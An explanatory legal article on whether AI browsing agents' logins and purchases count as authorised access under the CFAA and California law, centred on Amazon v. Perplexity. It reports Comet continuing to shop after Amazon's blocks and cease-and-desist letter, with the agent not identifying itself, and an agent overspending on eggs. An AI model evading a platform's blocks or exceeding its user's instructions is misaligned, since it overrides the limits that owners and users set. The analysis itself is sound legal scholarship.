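# What counts as authorized access when AI agents act for users

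## Computer misuse law and how AI agents use accounts

Computer misuse laws make it an offence to enter a computer system without permission, or to go further into it than permission allows. Congress wrote the main US law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), 18 U.S.C. § 1030, in the 1980s with human intruders in mind. Courts now apply it to AI agents, which are programs built on AI models that take actions on computers, such as clicking, logging in or buying, to complete a task.

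### One order, step by step

Suppose a customer of an online shop types to an AI agent, "Order the same coffee filters I bought last month." The customer is the user, the shop's owner is the platform, and the company that builds or runs the agent is the provider.

*Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop that begins when the model receives the user's instruction. The software observes the current state of the page, works out a next step, carries it out, and uses the result in its next decision. The user has not specified a product page, delivery address or maximum price, so the AI agent fills these in as it goes.

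The agent next needs to be logged in, because the order history is in the customer's account. Often this doesn't require typing a password. When a person signs in to a shop, the shop's server generates a cookie, a string of characters unique to that customer, and the browser stores it. On later visits, the browser sends the cookie back and the server recognises the customer. If an AI agent works in a browser where the user has already signed in, it can therefore use the account without logging in again, and every request it triggers carries the user's cookie.

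*What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026), a paper on the security of browsers used by AI agents, distinguishes two ways for an agent to read and act on a page, which some products combine. In the first, the code around the model turns the page's underlying structure into text and gives each element an identifier. The model names an identifier, and the code clicks that element. In the second, the model receives a picture of the page and picks the screen coordinates at which to click or type. Kang and colleagues point out that software working from the page's structure may take in content that is hidden or off-screen to a human visitor. An AI agent can therefore obtain information that its user never saw, and obtaining information is part of the CFAA offence.

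Finally, the AI agent puts the filters in the cart and pays. Some providers add a check here. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) announced a payment service, at first for some American subscribers, that lets AI agents complete purchases with the user's approval and without access to the card details. Current software can do all this easily. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) gave seven AI agents a shopping task that involved searching, applying filters, choosing an item and adding it to a cart, and all seven finished it.

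### Where the browser runs

Wang and colleagues sort AI agents by where they operate. A local AI agent, such as Anthropic's Claude for Chrome or Perplexity's Comet, works in a browser on the user's machine. OpenAI's Atlas, which the company has since withdrawn, was another (Hale, 2026, *OpenAI shuts down its Atlas browser after not even a year*). A cloud AI agent, such as Manus or ChatGPT Agent, works in a browser on a remote computer that the provider runs.

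The most detailed public account of a local design comes from litigation over Comet. EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation, Alliance for Responsible Data Collection* (2026), which the digital-rights group and four allies filed in support of Perplexity, describes three parts of the product: an ordinary browser on the user's computer, an assistant inside that browser that automates some of the browsing, and AI models on Perplexity's servers that choose the actions. Only the browser communicates with the shop. The assistant may send the user's instructions and information about the displayed page to Perplexity's servers, which return the next action, but the password stays on the user's device. This is an advocate's description, but it cites the court record, and the appeals court later described the traffic in much the same way.

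To the platform, a local AI agent therefore looks much like its user. The requests come from the user's home or office connection and carry the user's cookie, and the browser describes itself as any copy of Chrome would. Wang and colleagues found that most of the local products they tested reported the real properties of the machine they ran on. Skyvern, an open-source AI agent, was an exception. On a Mac where the others reported Los Angeles time, it reported New York time and a different screen size.

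With a cloud AI agent, the provider's computer contacts the shop. The network address belongs to the provider or its hosting company, and the cookie is stored on a machine the user does not own. The user therefore needs a way to log in from someone else's computer. *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature* (Voorhees, 2026) describes one that lets the user give the cloud browser access to sites that require a login without revealing the credentials to the model.

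Cloud browsers can also leave recognisable traces. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, Manus consistently reported 4 GB of memory, six processor cores and no installed fonts, which few home computers would. Some providers identify their traffic on purpose. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*, its cloud browser adds a cryptographic signature to each request so that websites can verify that the request came from ChatGPT. Of the 30 products surveyed in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), only seven published stable identifiers and address ranges, while six presented themselves as ordinary Chrome browsers on home or local connections.

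A platform can also look for signs of an AI agent in a visitor's typing, scrolling and mouse movement, which scripts on the page can record. Wang and colleagues used these signs to distinguish the seven AI agents from 56 student volunteers almost without error. Several of the agents, for example, pasted text into a field where a person would type it. But the test used a single website built for the purpose, and later agents may imitate people better. Cloudflare's commercial bot detection caught one of the same seven agents. A shop that wants to forbid AI agents may therefore be unable to tell which of its visitors are agents.

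### What the CFAA punishes

The provision that matters most for accounts is § 1030(a)(2). In the text that govinfo, the federal government's publishing service, carries, it covers anyone who gets information from a protected computer by intentionally accessing a computer without authorization or by exceeding the access they are authorized to have. (Separate branches cover financial records and federal departments.) Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, a law firm's note, breaks a civil claim into five elements. The plaintiff must show that the defendant

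1. intentionally accessed a computer,
2. without authorization or in excess of authorized access,
3. thereby obtaining information,
4. from a protected computer,
5. and causing at least $5,000 in total loss within one year.

A shop would have little trouble proving the third and fourth elements. An order history is information, and a protected computer includes any computer used in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce or communication. Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues (2020), in *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research*, note that courts have interpreted this broadly to cover any computer connected to the internet. The first two elements are harder. The statute defines fourteen terms, including "computer", "damage" and "loss", but not "access" or "authorization". It also doesn't explain what "intentionally" requires when a person gives the instruction and software chooses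 what to click.

"Without authorization" fits outsiders, such as a stranger who gets in with a stolen password. "Exceeds authorized access" fits insiders, and the statute defines it as using authorized access to a computer to get or change information there "that the accesser is not entitled so to obtain or alter". A clear example is a customer who may see their own orders and finds a way into other customers' orders. The definition's reach depends largely on the word "entitled". Federal appeals courts long disagreed about whether people exceed their access when they look up information they may see, but for an improper purpose. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that they do not.

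The same conduct can lead to a prosecution or to a private lawsuit. A first offence under § 1030(a)(2) carries up to one year in prison. The maximum rises to five years if the offender acted for commercial advantage or private financial gain, or to further another crime or tort, or if the information was worth more than $5,000. The maximum is ten years if the offender has an earlier conviction under the section. Attempts and conspiracies carry the same penalties.

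Anyone who suffers damage or loss from a violation may sue for compensation and an injunction within two years of the act or of discovering the damage. The suit must involve one of five listed kinds of harm. Four are serious or specialised, such as physical injury or a threat to public health, so a commercial plaintiff will normally rely on the remaining one, a loss of at least $5,000 to one or more persons during a one-year period. The criminal penalties have a separate $5,000 threshold, based on the value of the information taken. A prosecutor does not have to prove any loss to convict someone of the basic offence.

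"Loss" means the reasonable cost of responding to the offence, assessing the damage and restoring data or systems. Lost revenue counts only if it came from an interruption of service. An agent ordering coffee filters for one customer would hardly cause a shop $5,000 in loss. Investigating and blocking a product with many users easily could, which gives a platform a reason to sue the provider rather than individual customers. However, the statute does not allow civil actions for the negligent design or manufacture of software.

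California's counterpart is the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act (CDAFA), Penal Code § 502. Among other things, it covers anyone who "knowingly accesses and without permission takes, copies, or makes use of any data", as summarised in the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 22* (2009). Nossaman's *Strategies for Businesses Protecting Electronic Data within California* explains that the federal appeals court reads this as prohibiting taking or using data without permission, and as requiring only that the access itself be knowing. California's own courts have divided on the point.

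### The user's limit and the platform's limit

The word "authorization" in the CFAA leaves open whose authorization counts. When an AI agent uses an account, it could be the user's or the platform's. The user sets limits by telling the agent what to do, and the platform sets them by deciding who may use its system and how. An agent can exceed either party's limits while staying within the other's.

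In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai (2025) cite a shopping AI agent that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43 after taxes and fees as an example of what they call the errant tool problem, in which software exceeds its user's wishes. For the seller, this was an ordinary sale to an account holder. The user had a grievance, but nobody had accessed a computer against its owner's will.

Comet is the opposite case, in which customers got what they asked for but the site's owner had told the provider to stop. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform*, another law firm's note, reports that Comet logged in to customers' Amazon accounts, viewed products and started purchases on their behalf, and continued after Amazon had sent Perplexity a cease-and-desist letter. Amazon sued under both the CFAA and the CDAFA and won a preliminary injunction in March 2026. The Ninth Circuit, the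 federal appeals court for California and other western states, vacated the injunction in August, reasoning that the user, not Perplexity, had probably accessed Amazon's computers.

A local AI agent complicates this a little because the user owns one of the computers involved, and a laptop on the internet is also a protected computer. If the agent opened private files on the laptop that the user had placed off limits, it would be breaking a limit set by the computer's owner, and the user would be in the position that Amazon claimed for itself.

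### Two meanings of "agent"

In computing, an agent is anything that takes in its surroundings and acts on them in pursuit of an objective, without any requirement of consent or loyalty. For the legal meaning, Riedl and Desai quote the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a standard American summary of agency law. It defines agency as a relationship in which one person, the principal, agrees that another shall act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the other person agrees to do so. The legal agent then owes the principal loyalty. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) adds that a legal agent acting with authority can bind the principal in dealings with outsiders.

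Software fits this definition poorly. It does not agree to anything in the sense required, and it cannot answer for its mistakes. Riedl and Desai give the example of a human agent who is allowed to spend $100 on a delivery but spends $150. If the agent had no authority to overspend, the agent owes the principal the extra $50, which a program would have no money to pay. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) reports an apparent consensus that AI agents are not agents at common law, and quotes a 2006 legal commentary that says "a computer program is not capable of acting as a principal or an agent". It also mentions a possible middle position, that the case for applying agency law grows stronger as the software becomes more autonomous. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) proposes treating agency law as a list of harms for software designers to avoid, and warns against applying it directly to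 the software.

The two senses of "agent" need separate names because someone who hears that an "agent" logged in may assume it had its own authority, derived from the user, that the shop had to respect. Here, "AI agent" always means the software, and "legal agent" means a person or company that acts for a principal. A provider is a company, so it could become its user's legal agent if it agreed to act for the user and under the user's control. Supplying the software is not by itself such an agreement.

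## Whether the user, the AI agent or the provider accesses the computer

The CFAA punishes whoever "accesses" a computer without permission, so a court has to identify who accessed it before deciding what they had permission to do. If a customer types a password and opens an order history, the customer has clearly accessed the computer. If an AI agent opens it, the one accessing the computer could be the customer who gave the instruction, the software that carried it out, or the provider whose models determined the clicks. The Ninth Circuit had to choose among them in *Amazon v. Perplexity*. It was the first federal appeals court to rule on AI agents under the CFAA, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026).

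### Comet and Amazon's attempts to keep it out

*9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026), a post on the AI lawsuit blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, quotes the appeals court's description of "the Assistant", the AI feature in Perplexity's Comet browser. The Assistant takes screenshots of the browser view and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating Amazon.com. Only the user's browser contacts Amazon. The court noted that the Assistant "cannot operate wholly independently", since it needs both the user's direction and Perplexity's instructions.

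Perplexity receives information that came from Amazon. If the Assistant opens a user's purchase history, a screenshot of it can end up on Perplexity's servers. EFF confirms that Amazon complained of such transfers. Receiving the screenshot may count as obtaining information, but it is still an open question whether Perplexity accessed Amazon's computers.

According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products would not have permission to use the Amazon store. Perplexity went ahead anyway and declined to identify the Assistant in the user-agent string, the text a browser sends with each request to name itself. A distinctive string would have let Amazon recognise and block the Assistant. According to MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*, Amazon still tried technical blocks and sent a cease-and-desist demand,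 but alleged that Comet continued shopping despite both.

In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity in the federal trial court for northern California. According to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026), Amazon accused Perplexity of failing to disclose when its Comet browser was shopping for a real person and of refusing to stop when asked. Perplexity responded that "the only relevant access to Amazon's servers was by users of the Comet browser" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026).

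### The injunction of March 2026

On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies until the court decides the case. To get one, a plaintiff must show that it will probably win and would probably suffer harm that money cannot repair. The judge also weighs the hardship to each side and the public interest. Chesney found that Amazon would probably prove that Perplexity had accessed customers' accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's. The order barred the Assistant from Amazon.com and required Perplexity to destroy the data Comet had obtained.

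Chesney relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which the Ninth Circuit held that a platform may revoke a company's access even if users have shared their passwords with it. Jones Day notes that no court had previously applied that framework to AI agents. The precedent concerns whose permission counts. It was little help in deciding who had accessed Amazon's computers, because the *Power Ventures* court had largely assumed that the company, Power Ventures, had accessed Facebook's.

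EFF told the appeals court that Chesney's order seemed to rest on a misunderstanding of how Comet works. It also objected that Chesney had treated the finding that Amazon would probably win as enough to settle the public interest question. The lawyer Kieran McCarthy had called the order "a shockingly poor effort" to apply the CFAA to AI agents, and he repeats that criticism in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026).

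The ban never took effect because the Ninth Circuit paused it in the week it was due to start and kept it on hold during the appeal.

### How the appeals court reasoned

Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity's Bid for AI Bot Access to Amazon Raises Eyebrows* (2026) reported that, at the hearing on 11 June, the three judges pushed back on Perplexity's argument that AI agents gain authorised access through their users, though they struggled with both sides' arguments. Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be giving a key to Perplexity, which then enters Amazon's computers, according to an account carried by the financial website Stockopedia. "Much of this case turns on the proper analogy," Tung said. On 4 August, the panel ruled for Perplexity in an opinion by Judge Milan Smith.

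The panel first interpreted "access" to mean "entering a computer system itself", as quoted by Cooley. The Supreme Court had likewise described access in *Van Buren* as entering a system or a part of one, such as a folder or database. Under this definition, someone who phones a bank and persuades a clerk to look up an account doesn't access the bank's computer, because they influence it without entering it.

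The panel then read the word "whoever" as referring to a person and concluded that the Assistant, however advanced, "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". It cited a dictionary and a definition from the firearms chapter of the federal criminal code, which lists individuals, corporations, partnerships and other associations. Software is not on the list, so the AI agent itself cannot commit the offence.

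SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026) accurately presents the ruling as an explanation of why an AI agent doesn't "access" a website, but this is only part of the reasoning. The list includes corporations, and Perplexity is one, so calling the Assistant a tool doesn't settle whose tool it was when it opened the Amazon page. In different senses, the user was using it and Perplexity was controlling it.

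The panel concluded that the user accessed Amazon's servers, because the user's browser sent every request to Amazon and Perplexity's servers sent none. Smith wrote that Perplexity might receive screenshots and return instructions, but that those activities "by themselves" did not mean it had gained entry to Amazon's servers. The panel admitted that no earlier case matched perfectly. The closest was *Meta v. BrandTotal*, about a browser extension that passively collected data that Meta's servers had already sent to the user's computer. Ropes & Gray explain that the court in that case found no access by the extension's maker. The Assistant is more active, since its clicks cause new requests, but the panel gave more weight to the lack of direct contact between Perplexity and Amazon.

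However, the source of the requests cannot by itself determine who accessed a computer. If a thief remotely takes over someone's laptop and uses it to log in to the owner's bank account, every request reaches the bank from the owner's machine, but nobody would say that the owner accessed the bank's computer. Comet is different because its user asked for the help. The panel's conclusion therefore depends on two facts, that the requests came from the user's computer and that the user directed the Assistant. Amazon later focused on the second fact.

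### The rule of lenity

The panel supported its reading with the rule of lenity, under which courts interpret ambiguous criminal statutes in the defendant's favour. The usual reasons for the rule are that people should be able to tell in advance what is a crime, and that legislatures rather than judges should create crimes.

Amazon's case was civil, but the same words in § 1030 define both the crime and the wrong for which a company can sue, and they must have the same meaning in both kinds of case. The ACLU's *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), filed with the Knight First Amendment Institute in support of Perplexity, cites a 2009 Ninth Circuit decision on this point. Prosecutors could therefore also use a broad reading that helps Amazon against a competitor.

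According to Ropes & Gray, the panel said that covering Perplexity's conduct would take a "novel interpretation far afield" from the purpose of an anti-hacking law. It also worried that Amazon's theory could make criminals of users who had only asked a browser to help them shop. The worry is reasonable, but treating the user as the one who accesses the computer does not remove it, because the statute could then apply to the user. The panel's argument is better read as a reason for caution about the theory as a whole than as protection for users.

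The panel did not need to rely much on lenity. Courts normally turn to it when other methods leave a real doubt, and the panel had already reached its answer from the words "access" and "whoever".

### The California claim

Amazon's claim under the CDAFA failed for the same reason. The panel thought Amazon was unlikely to prove access under either statute (Ravia and Hammer, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Shopping Agent*).

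This part of the ruling is harder to defend. Unlike the CFAA, the CDAFA defines "access". EFF supported Perplexity but acknowledged that this definition governs the California claim. The definition covers gaining entry to a computer, instructing it, communicating with it, and causing input to it or output from it. Perplexity's servers send the Assistant instructions on what to click, and the click sends input to Amazon. In ordinary English, Perplexity has at least helped to cause that input.

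The panel accepted that the California statute is broader, but said that the "focus of the inquiry is still on the person accessing or causing the access", and that this person was the user. But two parties can cause the same access, and the click requires both the user's instruction and Perplexity's. A federal court's interpretation of state law does not bind California's courts, so they can read the statute differently.

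### What the ruling left open

The panel also found that the remaining considerations favoured Perplexity. Smith wrote that an injunction would leave consumers with less choice and "needlessly limit development of a nascent technology". The panel vacated Chesney's order and sent the case back.

The panel limited its holding to access under the CFAA, to the Assistant's dealings with Amazon.com, and to the evidence before it. "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI," it wrote, in a passage that McCarthy quotes. It did not consider whether Perplexity might be liable for the Assistant's actions on other grounds, such as tort, the law of civil wrongs. In a footnote, it added that Amazon may still regulate access through its terms of service with users.

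Because the panel found that Perplexity did not access Amazon's computers, it did not need to decide whether Amazon's refusal overrode the users' consent or whether Amazon's technical block was the kind of barrier the CFAA protects. A provider that does access a platform's computers would still face both questions.

### Paper towels

In April, Amazon had called Comet "a textbook violation" of federal and state law, according to Law360's *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026). After losing, Amazon argued in its petition for a rehearing, which MediaPost quotes, that a user who never chose to visit Amazon cannot be the one who accessed it. The petition gives the example of a user who types "order paper towels" without mentioning a shop. Perplexity's "reasoning layer" then picks Amazon, directs the Assistant to enter the store, presents the user's stored credentials and clicks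 through secured pages.

This is a good objection to the ACLU's account of the case. The ACLU argued that a service takes the user's place when it reaches information that the user may see, at the user's request and with the user's consent. For the purposes of the CFAA, it said, only the user acts, with the tool's assistance. This account fits a request to reorder last month's coffee filters from Amazon quite well. It fits less well if the user asked for paper towels and would have been equally happy with a different shop.

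The objection weakens EFF's account less, because that account depends on which computer communicates with Amazon, and a vague request does not change that. Even when the request is vague, the user is arguably still involved, since the user installed Comet, signed in to Amazon with it and left the session open.

Amazon's petition claims instead that "Perplexity made all the decisions". But a model, not a Perplexity employee, decided to order this user's paper towels from Amazon, and the panel had held that software is not a person. A court would need a rule for attributing the model's choice to Perplexity, and the CFAA requires the access to be intentional. Amazon could reply that Perplexity knew its product would enter the store and released it despite Amazon's objection. On that argument, Perplexity formed its intention when it designed the product, well before any particular order. The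 panel did not have to rule on this, although Judge John Hinderaker had asked at the hearing whether an AI agent ever has intent.

Amazon's petition also made the practical argument that website owners are "best positioned" to guard against the "rogue actions" of powerful AI agents, as quoted in MLex's *Amazon asks US appeals court to revisit case against Perplexity AI* (2026). A store owner can see things that no single customer can, such as thousands of AI agents making the same mistake at once. Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026) reports that in September an Amazon spokesperson compared shopping AI agents to food delivery apps, which the spokesperson said should operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. These are reasons to give platforms some control, but they don't show that Perplexity entered Amazon's computers, which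 the CFAA requires.

The two briefs supporting Perplexity responded that such control could do harm. EFF warned that if supplying a tool counted as access, a website could forbid password managers and screen readers for blind users by threatening their developers. It cited an example from 2020, when Facebook threatened the makers of the Friendly Social Browser under anti-hacking laws because their product changed how Facebook looked and worked. EFF also pointed out that Amazon's own shopping assistant, Rufus, covers only products sold on Amazon and doesn't compare prices elsewhere. Amazon therefore has a commercial reason to keep out an assistant that does.

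The ACLU was concerned with journalists and researchers, some of whom give volunteers browsers or extensions that record what a platform shows them. It argued that if a cease-and-desist letter were enough to make further access a crime, a platform could use one to stop an investigation it disliked. The brief cites a survey of 167 academics and researchers who had cancelled, stalled or redirected more than 100 studies of the social network X. Over half of those interviewed mentioned fearing that X would sue.

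The survey is evidence that legal threats deter research, though it doesn't separate the CFAA from other grounds on which X might sue. EFF's examples are less like Comet than its brief suggests. A password manager fills in a form that the user has opened, and a screen reader reads the page aloud. Neither receives instructions from a company's server about what to click next. A court could hold Perplexity responsible for sending Comet those instructions without restricting screen readers. The panel's simpler approach protects all of these tools, as long as the requests come from the user's machine.

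### If the browser runs on the provider's servers

If a cloud AI agent orders the coffee filters, the provider's machine, rather than the user's laptop, contacts the shop and receives the order history.

Most of the panel's reasoning still applies when the provider's own computer communicates with the platform. Access still means entry, and the software is still a tool. The difference is that Perplexity's computers did not communicate with Amazon's. *BrandTotal* is also of little help, because the data hasn't already arrived on the user's own machine. Ropes & Gray tells AI companies that a design in which an AI agent contacts a third party's servers directly may lead to a different result.

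EFF welcomed the August ruling as a "commonsense technical interpretation" of the CFAA. For a cloud browser, that interpretation suggests that the provider is the one accessing the computer. The ACLU's argument fits a cloud browser better, because a user can direct a tool in a data centre just as they can direct one on a laptop.

The provider of a cloud AI agent does more than a company that rents out computers, though it might compare itself to one. If someone rents a remote server, opens a browser on it and visits an online shop, the shop would be unlikely to accuse the rental company of the visit. The renter chooses each click, and the company's machine only relays it. The agent's provider runs the machine and also supplies the model that chooses the clicks, while the user contributes the task, the login and perhaps a final approval. On the access element, a platform would therefore have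 a considerably stronger claim against this provider than Amazon had against Perplexity, although it would still have to prove the other elements.

A law against entering computers has to attach to some event, and server logs can show where a request came from. Still, it may seem strange that the same request, carried out by the same model, could lead to liability or not depending on where the browser runs, which the user may not know. In practice, this distinction gives providers a legal reason to keep the browser on the user's device.

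### Cablevision and the ticket brokers

In comments added to McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman recalls two earlier cases that raised a similar question and support different answers.

Copyright liability can depend on who made a copy, much as CFAA liability can depend on who accessed a computer. In the 2008 *Cablevision* case, a cable company offered a video recording service that stored recordings on its own equipment instead of in a box under the customer's television. The court held that the customers made the copies, because they pressed the button to record.

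This is the most useful precedent for a cloud provider because it shows that the company that owns the machine is not always the one who acts. But a record button leaves very little to decide, because the system records whatever programme the customer picks. A user who tells an AI agent to "order paper towels" leaves the choice of shop, brand and price to the model. The comparison is closer when the agent shows the user a filled cart and waits for approval, though by then it has already opened the account and read the information in it.

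The other case is *Ticketmaster v. RMG* (2007). Goldman warns that its facts remain murky, but understands that RMG supplied software that ticket brokers ran to grab scarce tickets from Ticketmaster's website, and that RMG relayed the purchase requests through many network addresses associated with it, which made the requests harder to block. Ticketmaster won against RMG on several legal theories. Goldman wonders whether the Ninth Circuit's reasoning means Ticketmaster should have pursued only the brokers, or whether *Ticketmaster v. RMG* instead suggests that Amazon should beat Perplexity on other grounds.

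Goldman reconciles the cases by looking closely at what each provider does to help its users. A provider that does enough crosses what Goldman calls an "undefined and currently invisible line" and becomes the one who acts. Relaying users' requests is a plausible place to draw that line. If Goldman has the facts right, requests reached Ticketmaster through addresses connected with RMG, while Perplexity's equipment was never in the path between the user and Amazon. Declining to identify the Assistant made Comet harder to spot, but it did not put Perplexity's machines in contact with Amazon. A provider that kept the browser on the user's laptop but routed its traffic through the provider's own addresses to get around a block would look much more like RMG.

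It could also matter whether an AI agent starts visits on its own schedule, long after the user's last instruction, or keeps working in an account the user has forgotten. The traffic would still come from the user's machine, but the user would be giving the agent little direction. Goldman expects a test of this kind to produce inconsistent results and high defence costs. Each case would depend on engineering details, and a provider might have to go through much of a lawsuit before learning how the test applied to its agent.

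### The case since August

Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit on 18 August to rehear the case en banc, which there means before eleven judges. Besides the paper towels argument, it objected that the panel had applied the wrong standard of review, according to Mealey's *Amazon Asks Ninth Circuit For En Banc Review* (2026). Appeals courts are supposed to give some deference to a trial judge's decision on a preliminary injunction, especially on the facts. Amazon also feared that the ruling would "occupy the field" where there was little other case law. The court refused on 10 September, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported. The ruling therefore remains in force as precedent for federal trial courts in the Ninth Circuit's western states, although the refusal does not mean that the other judges endorse the panel's reasoning.

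The lawsuit continues, and on 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies more on contract law. Constantin reports that the complaint also accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. That accusation could matter a great deal, because the panel ruled only on the record before it. Evidence that Perplexity's servers had contacted Amazon directly, for example, would remove the factual basis for the appeal ruling. Everything-PR's *Ninth Circuit Sides With Perplexity Over Amazon* (2026) reports that at the end of November 2026 the case was back with the district court, which had not yet decided whether Perplexity broke the law.

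## Passwords, technical blocks and terms of service as limits on access

Once a court knows who accessed a computer, it must decide whether that person broke a limit that the CFAA enforces. The limits that website owners set vary widely in strength. The News/Media Alliance (2026), a trade group for more than 2,200 American publishers, described its members' methods in a brief supporting Amazon. A paywall or registration wall shows articles only to visitors who log in. Bot-blocking services such as Cloudflare's analyse traffic and block visitors that look automated. A robots.txt file lists which parts of a site bots may visit, but bots can ignore it. Terms of service state limits without technically enforcing them.

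A password is the strongest of these limits, and using a stolen one to enter an account is unlawful under any reading of the statute. Terms of service are the weakest, and American courts now mostly treat breaching them as a matter of contract law. A technical block that detects AI agents and shuts them out is harder to rank, because the user's password still works.

### Prosecutions for breaking the rules

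In 2008, federal prosecutors in Los Angeles charged Lori Drew under the CFAA. She and others had used a fake MySpace profile of a teenage boy to befriend a 13-year-old girl, Megan Meier, who killed herself after the "boy" turned on her. MySpace's terms required users to give truthful information about themselves, and the prosecutors argued that breaking the terms made Drew's access unauthorised. The jury convicted Drew of misdemeanours, but the trial judge set the verdict aside in 2009. The judge reasoned that if every deliberate breach of a website's terms were a crime, website owners would in effect be writing criminal law, and users would have no fair warning of what was illegal.

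The Ninth Circuit reached a similar result for workplaces in *United States v. Nosal* (2012), known as Nosal I because the case later returned to the court. David Nosal had left the recruitment firm Korn/Ferry and persuaded former colleagues to download contact details from its confidential database for a competing business. The colleagues could open the database, but company policy forbade them to disclose its contents. The court held that "exceeds authorized access" covers breaking limits on access to information, not limits on its use. Otherwise, the court reasoned, employees might be criminals for playing sudoku on office computers, as might ordinary internet users for breaking website terms that are vague, seldom read and subject to change without notice. EFF quotes the court's worry that a law against hacking would become "a sweeping Internet-policing mandate".

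At least four other federal appeals courts read the statute more broadly, so that using access for a forbidden purpose could make that access unauthorized. The Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *Van Buren* appears to have settled the disagreement.

### Van Buren and the licence plate search

In an FBI sting, Andrew Albo offered Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, about $5,000 to look up a licence plate, supposedly to find out whether a woman Albo had met was an undercover officer. Van Buren ran the search with valid credentials, but department policy allowed officers to use the database only for police work. A jury convicted him under the CFAA, and the judge sentenced him to 18 months.

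Van Buren had permission to use the database, so the case depended on whether he had exceeded it. Under the statute, people exceed their authorized access when they use it to obtain information that they are "not entitled so to obtain". Much of the argument concerned the word "so", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). The government took it to mean "in that manner or circumstance". On this reading, Van Buren was entitled to the licence plate record for police work but not for money. His lawyers took "so" to refer to the method the definition had just described, using a computer that one has permission to access. On their reading, if Van Buren could get the record that way for any purpose, he was entitled "so" to obtain it.

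The Court adopted Van Buren's reading by six votes to three, in an opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett. It objected that the government's reading would include any limit on the circumstances in which a person may obtain information, from any source, including a private agreement. In the opinion's example, a person with access to Folder Y does not violate the CFAA by taking information from it, even for a forbidden purpose, but may well violate it by taking information from Folder X, which is off limits to them.

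The Court described its test as "a gates-up-or-down inquiry", meaning that a person either can or cannot get in. In *The Supreme Court Reins In the CFAA in Van Buren* (2021), the law professor Orin Kerr explains that the test applies both to outsiders entering a computer and to insiders entering a closed part of one. Van Buren could get into the licence plate database, and his department's rule about the purposes for which he could use it did not change that.

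The majority also warned that the government's reading would criminalise "a breathtaking amount of commonplace computer activity". An employee who read the news on a work computer could be guilty, as could someone who embellished a dating profile or used a pseudonym on Facebook against the site's rules. The Court had already reached its answer from the text, so this was a supporting argument, but it applies directly to AI agents. If breaking a rule against AI agents made access criminal, a shop could edit its terms and thereby criminalise access by millions of customers who use agents.

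Justice Clarence Thomas, dissenting with Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Samuel Alito, thought that whether a person is entitled to do something normally depends on the circumstances. A valet, for example, may park a customer's car but may not take it for a joyride. On this view, a shop could plausibly entitle customers to use their accounts themselves but not to send an AI agent, which would be much harder under the majority's view.

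### Whether a contract can be a gate

The Court did not define what counts as a gate. In footnote 8, it declined to decide whether the inquiry depends only on technological limits or "also looks to limits contained in contracts or policies". Kerr says this puzzled him at first, because the Court had just refused to let a policy decide the case.

One way to reconcile the two is to distinguish rules about why someone may use a computer from rules about which parts of it they may open. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of an employee who plays solitaire at work. If the employer only restricts computers to business use, the employee does not violate the CFAA. If the employer instead forbids anyone to open the "games" folder, the employee might violate it, even if the folder has no password. But the Service also notes that several passages in the opinion seem to require some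 kind of hacking, and these are difficult to reconcile with liability for opening a folder that has no password.

Lawyers could also reword a rule about use as a rule about access. A shop that bans AI agents could rewrite its terms to say that customers may not enter their accounts with one. EFF notes that the Court rejected a similar argument in *Van Buren*. The government had tried to distinguish a police department's rule against using a database for a private purpose from a rule against using information from the database for that purpose, and to treat the first as an access rule. The shop's rewording would probably fail too.

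Another possibility is that the test is mostly technological but takes written rules into account. For example, an employer might put a password on a folder and then share it with all staff under a policy inviting them to use it. The password alone would give the wrong idea of who may open the folder. Or the Court may have wanted to leave room for earlier decisions about cease-and-desist letters.

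Footnote 9 points more clearly towards passwords. In it, the Court observed that Congress had also banned trafficking in passwords, and that this ban concerns authentication, a check on whether someone's credentials let them past a gate. Kerr develops the point in *Focusing the CFAA in Van Buren* (2021), arguing that a user should count as violating the CFAA only if they bypass an authentication gate designed to limit access to certain users. Kerr has an interest in the outcome because he urged a code-based test on the Court in a brief that footnote 8 cites. He acknowledges that *Van Buren* doesn't require the authentication test.

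Kerr also distinguishes real barriers from what he calls "speed bumps", which slow people down without making their entry a trespass. Both can consist of code, and whether a measure counts as a real barrier depends partly on shared views about what invades someone's private space. That test may work for email accounts, where most people agree, but people have had little time to form shared views about AI agents.

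### LinkedIn's public profiles

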